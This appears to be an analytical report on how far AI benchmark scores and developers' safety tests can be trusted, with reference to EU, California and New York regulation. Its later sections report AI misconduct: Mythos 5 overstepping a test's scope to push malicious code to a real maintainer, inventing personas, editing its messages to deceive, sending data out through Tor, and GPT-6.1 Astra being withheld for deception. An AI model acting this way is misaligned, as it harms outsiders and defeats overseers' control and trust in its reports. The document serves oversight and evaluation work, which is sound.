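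The Stanford economists took their main ranking of occupations by exposure to AI from a study led by OpenAI researchers. They used Anthropic's index to separate jobs where AI replaces work from jobs where it assists, and found that the falls in employment were concentrated in jobs where Claude's users mostly delegated whole tasks. ADP has no stake in which jobs AI affects, but the economists relied on research by companies that do when choosing which jobs to compare.

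## Benchmark scores as measures of what AI can do

Ranking occupations by their exposure to AI, as the Stanford economists did, requires a judgement about what AI can do. Governments mostly take that judgement from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 100 per cent and 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar puzzle games. Both scores are genuine, and they differ because of the software that connected the model to the games.

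### How a score is made

A benchmark score can change with the choice of tasks, the test setup and the rule that turns answers into a number. The test setup covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts and spending limit the model gets.

The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. Epoch AI, a research institute that builds and runs benchmarks, combines the results of many of them into an index. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

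The number of attempts matters even more. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on any one try, then over *k* independent tries:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance of success every time = *p*^*k*

A model that solves a problem on seven tries out of ten has a 99.8 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five tries, but only a 17 per cent chance of solving it all five times. A mathematician who can throw away wrong proofs may reasonably care about the first number, but a hospital should care about the second.

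Even a model with a 97 per cent chance of success on each try would get five tries in a row right only about 86 per cent of the time. A 3 per cent error rate therefore matters to someone who needs the same answer every day.

Benchmark scores can also mislead because a model trained on the test questions may simply repeat the solutions, so testers try to keep the questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI-3, publishes some tasks for anyone to practise on and keeps a fully private set for its competition. It tests commercial models on a third, "semi-private" set, because these models run on their developers' servers and every test sends the tasks to the developer. ARC Prize makes the companies agree not to keep the data, but accepts that some of it may leak over time. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation publishes record scores only for the two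 hidden sets.

As with the robot federation's returns, the secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the tasks.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, when the best models could solve about 2 per cent of them. In December OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25 per cent. Few people outside the two organisations knew that OpenAI had paid for the problems.

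Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes OpenAI's role in the benchmark. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a reserved set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. The contract barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as its sponsor but did not explain who could see the solutions, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know.

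The details came out in January 2025, after a thread on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew a reply from Epoch. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't prevent a company that holds the answers from using them to choose between versions of a model or to adjust its prompts, either of which would raise the score.

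When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath and got about 10 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in OpenAI's own December test. The difference may have innocent explanations, though many readers took it as proof that OpenAI's score was fake. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing time or a different selection of problems (180, where Epoch used 290). The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested. Even so, 25 per cent was not a good guide to what a customer or a government could get from the product in April.

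The reserved problems allow a more direct test for leaks. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions OpenAI holds, they should do better on those problems than on the reserved ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| | Problems | Solutions OpenAI holds | Solved where OpenAI holds the solution | Solved where it does not |
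|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

The first row is consistent with a leak, but the second, for Tier 4, points the other way. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, which is unsurprising for Tier 4, where the comparison is between 7 of 28 problems solved and 11 of the 20 reserved ones. Tier 4 is still the better test for a leak, because Epoch withholds those 20 problems completely. In the lower tiers, OpenAI has the wording of every problem, including those whose solutions Epoch withholds, so its staff could have worked out the answers themselves.

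There is also little sign that OpenAI's access to some of the problems inflated the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro. It solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs and eight across both, which gives a score of 13 per cent for one run or 17 per cent for the two combined. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had never received five of the eight.

The answer key had a larger fault. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of the benchmark that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together well over a third of the collection. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed much the same, and infers that the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. If so, both of the well-known o3 scores were probably somewhat too low. A plot of Tier 4 scores through 2026 will also show a jump in June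 caused by the revision rather than by better models, much like the jump in the Census Bureau's AI series when the Bureau changed one phrase.

GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6 per cent on the revised Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98 and describes the tier as saturated. According to systems-analysis.ru, the revised tier has 43 problems, two of which are public and excluded from the score. A score of 97.6 per cent is therefore consistent with solving 40 of the remaining 41. Tier 4 can no longer show which of two leading models is better at mathematics. Epoch also runs a collection of unsolved research questions, so no sponsor can have the answers in advance. Specialist mathematicians and purpose-built programs check the solutions.

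### LMArena and the best of 27

LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots, has no answer key at all. A visitor types a request, receives replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A lead of 20 points therefore means that A wins about 53 per cent of its comparisons with B.

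*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that LMArena let some large developers test many unannounced variants of a model in private and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates ratings even if nobody cheats, because every rating includes some random error. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average, while the rating of a developer that submitted a single model has no such upward bias.

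The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 30 per cent. A developer with more votes to study can learn more about what voters like.

LMArena's operators replied that they had published their policy on testing before release, that any developer could use such testing, and that several of the study's numbers were wrong, including those on how the site treated open models. They also argued that finding out which variant people prefer is a legitimate use of the site. That is true for a product team, but the winner's rating can mislead readers who treat it as a measurement. The bonus from choosing the highest-rated variant should fade if the site keeps collecting votes on the released model and gives them more weight than the early ones, so the operators' position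 is stronger for models that have been out for some months.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and both sides of this dispute had something to gain. But an earlier example from Meta needs no statistics. In April 2025 the company advertised a rating that put Llama 4 Maverick second on the leaderboard. That rating belonged to an experimental variant tuned for conversation, and the version people could download later ranked around 32nd.

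### ARC-AGI-3 and the two test setups

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays simple grid games without being told the rules or the aim. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who played the same games. ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, and for months the leading models did very badly. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, scored 7.8 per cent.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the test setup. The standard setup threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and a few short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with a summary of earlier play. GPT-5.6 Sol's score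 on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI reasonably argues that customers get these settings in its products, so a test without them measures something nobody uses. It advised anyone comparing models to rely on tests that use these settings, which in effect asks testers to run each developer's preferred software. ARC Prize had chosen a plain interface so that every company's model would face the same conditions.

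Five weeks later, the foundation responded by reporting both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* introduced a second setup, the "provider adapter", which lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. The table combines its figures for GPT-6 Astra with later results that Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* for the news site Paktechstan.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
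|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

The models rank differently on the two setups. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup, where it scored 11 points higher than the model that scored 100 per cent on the other setup.

GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of effort show how much a score can depend on the test setup. With its reasoning switched off, the model scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard one. The adapted run that reached 99.9 per cent was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098 in the standard setup. Within the standard setup, the model scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning off and only 17.5 per cent at low effort. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning works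 through the problem in its visible notes, which the standard setup keeps. If that is right, the standard setup partly measures how a model takes notes.

A widely repeated comparison gave GPT-6 Astra 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different setups, and acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had printed them side by side. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7 per cent against Sol's 7.8, which was still a remarkable jump. The error exaggerated real progress, whereas the old figure in the robot density case had ranked China and the United States in the wrong order.

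ARC Prize publishes enough detail for readers to find problems with its testing. Its policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs in its table cost more, from $17,332 to almost $50,000. The policy also bases each score on a single run, so readers cannot tell how much a second run would differ. A margin of error matters little for a gap of 37 points, but it is needed to interpret the gap between two models that scored 97.5 and 99.9.

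A score of 100 per cent does not mean that a model can do everything a person can, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It is still well above ordinary human play, since OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra beat that baseline on 96 per cent of levels in the adapted setup, but ARC Prize declined to call the result proof of artificial general intelligence.

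The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that a model can get a perfect benchmark score and still disappoint users. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report, announced the model's 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 alongside complaints from early testers. One called it OpenAI's worst model launch ever, but praised its code reviews and its skill with computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found feedback mostly negative and thought the model very good at hard problems but poor at working out what a user wanted. ARC-AGI-3 does not test the second ability, because its games include no one whose wishes the model has to work out.

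### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Two reviews from 2025 suggest that the faults in these three cases are common, though most benchmarks attract far less scrutiny. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reviewed about 100 studies from the previous ten years that criticised benchmarks. Recurring complaints included biased datasets, poor documentation, test questions that had leaked into training data, and developers who tuned their models to the test. The researchers also objected that models are often tested once and by themselves, when people use them over many exchanges and together with other software. Because the review covered only studies that criticised benchmarks, it cannot show what share of benchmarks have each fault.

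*Measuring What Matters*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reports a review in which 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences to see whether each measured what it claimed to. Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. Many claimed to measure something broad, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it.

For policy, leaving a term such as "reasoning" undefined is a more serious fault than omitting a significance test. A missing test matters when two scores are close, and officials can often ignore small differences. But a minister who reads that a model has reached a certain level of "reasoning" will supply their own meaning, and FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and an LMArena rating would each support a different one.

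### From scores to rules

The European Union's AI Act includes benchmark results among the criteria for deciding which general-purpose models have "systemic risk". Providers of these models have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These cover the model's size, its training data and computing power, the kinds of input and output it handles, how many businesses and people use it, and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations of its capabilities.

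The Annex names no benchmark and no test setup. This is sensible in that any test named in 2024 would be useless by now, but it leaves the Commission to decide whether to judge a model like Gemini 4 Argon by its score of 49.8 in one setup or 97.5 in another. For the Act's purpose, which is to judge how much harm a model might do, the higher score is probably the better guide, because anyone serious about using a model will give it a decent setup.

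The Annex also gives developers trying to stay below a regulatory threshold a reason to seek the lowest score they can defend, whereas developers launching a product usually want the highest. OpenAI's experiment showed that a plain setup can cut a score to a third, so a developer could report a much lower score without making a false statement. Governments that want to use scores as evidence of danger would have to specify the setup themselves or have their own institutes run the tests.

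People debating export controls use scores to measure how far one country is ahead of another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, whose published scores came close to those of OpenAI's best public model. Some commentators concluded that American limits on chip sales to China had failed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied in an essay that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices, and that the controls mattered more than ever. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and had supported the controls. Both sides accepted the scores but disagreed about which American model to compare them with.

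Differences in setup make such comparisons even less exact. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running for nine hours on a single graphics processor. It was built around an open Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 on the standard setup. The two were tested on different sets of games, and Frieder's agents could write programs and keep files, which the standard setup does not allow. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices combined. A lead in benchmark points can therefore shrink or vanish when a rival does good engineering around a weaker model, and chip controls do little to prevent that.

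The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for some 30 governments, shows how quickly a company's result can reach officials. The text of the first edition, published in January 2025, was finished before OpenAI announced o3, so Bengio added a note saying that OpenAI's early test results showed a large advance in programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Later models have shown that he was right about the direction. But the results came from a model nobody outside OpenAI could use, and Epoch did not publish its lower figure for the released version until three months later.

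### The case for developers' scores

Some reliance on developers is unavoidable because they have the models first. If governments ignored every score until outsiders had repeated it, they would learn about new abilities weeks or months late. Outside testers also often depend on developers for early access. Epoch could publish its GPT-5.4 results promptly because it had access before the release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the critic Gary Marcus (2026) complained that early access to the model went to enthusiasts and not to sceptics, although he thought the model impressive.

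The better defence is that others can repeat the tests. ARC Prize publishes its testing software, the settings for each model and move-by-move recordings of the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI could diagnose the standard setup only because this material was public, and other developers could check its diagnosis on the same games. Nobody could check the ten companies' returns behind the estimated cost of a new drug in this way. The most striking scores have mostly held up under such checks. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra itself and confirmed the 99.9 per cent, and the reserved FrontierMath problems gave no clear sign of a leak.

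Confirmation covers only the scores that somebody chose to publish or repeat. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 were "somewhat selected" to make the model look good, and that some showed only OpenAI's models. A reader can verify every score on such a chart and still rank the models wrongly. Epoch's index partly solves this because Epoch chooses the tests, rather than the developer.

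Another difficulty is that independent testers need funding, and some of it comes from AI companies. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and ARC Prize accepts donations and free computing from AI companies. ARC Prize discloses its donors, gives them no access to the hidden tasks and bars staff with a stake in a company from decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review its methods, but not individual results. FrontierMath started with weaker protections and got better ones only after the mathematicians who wrote its problems learned that OpenAI was paying.

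## Company safety tests as evidence for regulators

Anyone with an account and enough money can rerun many capability benchmarks once a model is on sale. Safety tests are harder to repeat because the developer chooses the scenarios and runs most of them before release. The developer then publishes the results in a system card. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have based much of their oversight of the largest models on such self-assessments.

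### From a test to a sentence

A system card can run to more than two hundred pages. It usually covers how much a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network, how well its safeguards hold, and how easily outsiders can trick it. The card's alignment assessment covers whether the model does what its developer intends, especially when it works for hours without supervision.

Cards include bad results as well as good ones. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, a model restricted to selected American organisations, Anthropic reports the best score yet on a test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. An outside firm, Gray Swan, built the test, so this is one of the easier claims to check. Anthropic also reports problems with child safety. It dealt with them mostly by changing the standing instructions of its own chat service,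 and that change does not apply to products that businesses build directly on the model.

Another finding in the card is harder to check. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8, an earlier model, in tests of behaviour. According to Anthropic's cards since 2025, staff usually write many scenarios for such comparisons. One AI model plays the user and the surrounding software and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and another scores the transcript for traits such as deception. Staff then compare the average scores with those of earlier models.

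Anthropic has released Petri, a tool that works in much the same way, so a researcher with access to a model can run a similar audit. But without the transcripts, nobody outside the company can recompute Anthropic's averages or find out how many scenarios tested any one kind of misconduct.

Companies can also revise safety claims after publishing them. Three days after Anthropic released its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the earlier Mythos Preview, it clarified that its staff had tried to defeat only one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. Anthropic listed the change at the front of the document, but readers could learn of the difference only from the company.

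### What the three laws require

The laws differ mainly in what an authority can do with a report it doubts.

| Law | What the developer submits | Who receives it | Raw data | Rerunning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | A risk report on each model, and incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | Random samples, and more on request | Allowed |
| California's SB 53 | A public report on each model, incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Not provided for | Not provided for |
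| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public safety framework and incident reports | The public and the state | Not provided for | Not provided for |

Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks, reduce the ones they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

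A signatory normally sends the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on sale. The report has to include at least five inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, picked at random, so the developer cannot send only its best examples. Five is a small number, though. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, then:

chance that five samples include a case = 1 − (1 − *p*)^5

If a model misbehaves in 60 per cent of runs, five random samples have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of those runs. The chance falls to 41 per cent if the model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs, and to about 5 per cent if it misbehaves in 1 per cent. The samples help officials understand a test, but officials would need many more to measure how often something rare happens. The code allows them to ask for more.

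The code also calls for developers to use independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer cannot find qualified people. If the Commission still has doubts after reading the paperwork, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

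California relies more on public disclosure. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk that states how far outsiders took part. A materially false or misleading statement about such risks can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. But the state has no routine access to transcripts, so it would probably learn of a false statement from a whistleblower, whom the law protects.

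Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The term mainly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their own developer to escape its controls. It would probably not have covered a British test in July 2026 in which Mythos 5 deceived strangers but nobody was hurt.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that rewrote it along the lines of California's law, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

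None of the three laws requires developers to file a plan for each test before running it, as drug makers must with the FDA. A developer can therefore run ten tests for deception and decide afterwards which to include in the summary.

### On whose terms governments test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, run their own tests on AI models. Developers give them unreleased models voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor that cover access before and after release, in return for feedback on safety. Neither institute can block a release.

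Government testers can get extensive access to a company's models when relations between them are good. AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, along with two earlier Claude models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports Anthropic's September 2025 statement that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, in configurations the public never sees, and with internal security information. The testers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

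*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported that, a year later, the company kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI until after its release. AISI had published an account of Mythos 5's misconduct only weeks before, which could suggest retaliation, but a White House request may also explain the decision. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from the British until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy doesn't fully explain the decision, since AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 when only selected American organisations could use it.

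The institute did get Mythos 5.1 in time for an analysis it published in the autumn. But testers who get access after launch cannot help change the safeguards before customers rely on them.

Testers with early access may still have little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

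Regulators can test open models without negotiating access. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey hidden instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

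The large gap in the figures is probably real. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the figures as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, and his department promotes American technology. A government tester can have a stake in the result too, though in this case anyone could download the same models and test them.

### The July test of Mythos 5

The institutes have the strongest claim to independence when they can see what a developer sees. AISI had that access in its most important test of 2026, but the test went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and connected the models to the open internet, which was its standard practice.

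Mythos 5 went beyond the simulation's intended targets and proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting the code, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped the tests within about an hour. They found no resulting harm.

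AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are uncertain because the runs were not independent of each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. A margin of error that assumes independence would therefore be too narrow.

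AISI and Anthropic both had something to defend. AISI had built the test, misconfigured some of the tasks so that they seemed impossible to solve as intended, and given no instruction against approaching real people, while Anthropic had built the model. Anthropic's first response, reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), emphasised the testing, saying the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about safe evaluation. By the end of August the company also blamed the model's behaviour, and in October Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined what that behaviour revealed about the model's alignment.

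AISI published its own analysis the same day. A few researchers at each organisation read the full transcripts under agreed terms, while a larger group saw redacted versions. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit evaluator, for an independent review. Roche had offered the Tamiflu reviewers data under an agreement that would itself be secret. The public cannot read the full AISI transcripts either, but it knows who can, and three organisations with different interests will have examined them.

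Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. On long tasks, software replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. When asked directly in the same circumstances, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

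Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model often justified its actions with bad inferences. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. These inferences all favoured carrying on, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but cannot confirm this without Anthropic's training records. Their other findings required the original transcripts, the model's full private reasoning and a version of the model without filters, none of which ordinary customers get.

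### One hundred simulated attacks

The institute then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Each gives a model a cybersecurity challenge, a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
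| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Mythos 5 did this more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's system card had found roughly comparable. The card may still have been accurate. AISI chose to test this behaviour because Mythos 5 had already shown it, and Opus 4.8 often ran out of room before it finished, so its true rate could be higher. The card's comparison also covered many kinds of behaviour at once. Suppose 10 scenarios in an audit of 1,000 gave a model the chance to attack a stranger. At AISI's rates, Mythos 5 would do so in six and Opus 4.8 in about one, and Mythos 5's overall rate of misconduct would be only half a percentage point higher. An official who saw only the average would have had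 no warning of what happened in July.

Anthropic's own tests sometimes produce less favourable results than outside tests. A company assessment that Ticong describes found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent with Mythos 5. The Mythos 5.1 figure is about a hundred times AISI's rate. The scenarios and the definition of harm differed, so neither figure is wrong, but a regulator who received only one would form a very different view of the new model depending on which it was.

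Models often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens any tester's results. In 89 per cent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether the newer Claude models behave better or just recognise tests more often.

AISI's independence is also limited. It ran the scenarios with its own version of Petri, a tool Anthropic originally released, and simulated the surroundings with Opus 5, which was also one of the eight models tested. I doubt this changed the ranking much, because the gaps are so large, but a second run with another company's model in that role would be an easy check.

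AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) on 28 September, after the model was out. The model had attempted these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI released it anyway. AISI had turned off the model's filters against cyberattacks, which may well stop most such attacks in ordinary use.

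### The model OpenAI held back

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations, which tested how well it kept within its authority and how well it reported what it had done.

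A company has little reason to invent a failure that stops its own launch, so OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor is credible. But people outside the company had to take on trust how much worse it was, how many scenarios OpenAI ran and where it had set the bar. The predecessor was GPT-6 Astra, the model that attacked outsiders in 32 per cent of AISI's simulations. If OpenAI's tests measured similar conduct, the bar was not especially high, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they did. The decision not to launch could also have been easier if the product was disappointing.

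The three laws would not settle this. California requires a public report only when a company deploys a model, and the EU's code requires a report only when the company sells it, so a model that never leaves the company needs neither. California would still receive a summary of any catastrophic risk from using the model internally. Failed antidepressant trials were also left out of the journals, but the FDA had them on file.

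### Outside evaluators and the case against them

Government institutes are small and depend on invitation, so some researchers want more outsiders to test models. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue that a developer's staff cannot foresee every way people will use a model. Outsiders who look for flaws may break the company's terms of service and risk losing their accounts or being sued. The paper proposes standard flaw reports and programmes that protect researchers who act in good faith, as software companies do for people who report security holes. It also proposes a way to share reports with other developers, because a flaw in one model often appears in rival models.

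These protections would help most with products already on sale. A researcher with a protected account would still have lacked the unfiltered model and private reasoning that AISI used in its analysis. Developers would have to grant deeper access, which they oppose on grounds of security, speed and cost.

The security objection became stronger in 2026. Besides the July test, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude reached real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had built all four evaluations and mistakenly connected Claude to the internet while telling it that it had no connection. Anthropic had reported three of the incidents in July (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Full transcripts of such tests can also contain usable attack methods. Both problems have partial remedies. AISI ran its later scenarios entirely in simulation,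 and its agreement with Anthropic let only a few people see the full transcripts.

Speed is the harder problem, because a model can easily be replaced before a two-month review of it ends. OpenAI, for example, planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with a new version within weeks. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. It therefore takes a different approach to the speed problem and recommends release in stages, continuous monitoring and repeated authorisation, with tests before launch as one part of the process. Outside evaluators could do much of that work without delaying a launch.

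CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, complained in 2025 that external risk assessments in a draft of the EU's code were too burdensome. Such assessments do require work to prepare access, answer questions and remove secrets from transcripts, and this would burden a small developer more than a large one. But the largest companies already do far more checking themselves. In its review of the four incidents, Anthropic had Claude read 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. No outside team could match that volume, but it could read a random sample and compare its judgements with Claude's. Anthropic has since agreed to an outside investigation by METR, which covers transcripts, staff interviews and a period of eight weeks.

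## What governments would need to measure AI independently

METR could investigate Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. A government that wanted to measure AI without relying on companies' consent would need legal power to demand data, an up-to-date list of organizations to ask, staff who can run tests, early access to models, a secure way to hold trade secrets, and a practice of publishing its methods and corrections. Most of these already exist somewhere, though usually in agencies that measure something other than AI.

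### The power to make companies answer

Since 2024 the European Union has required data centres, which house the computers that run AI models, to report their electricity and water use every year if their computing equipment can draw 500 kilowatts or more. About 770 reported in the first round, roughly a third of the number the European Commission thought the rule covered. National governments set the penalties, and where these are weak, reporting is close to voluntary. The Commission publishes only totals, so residents cannot use them to find out how much water a particular site uses.

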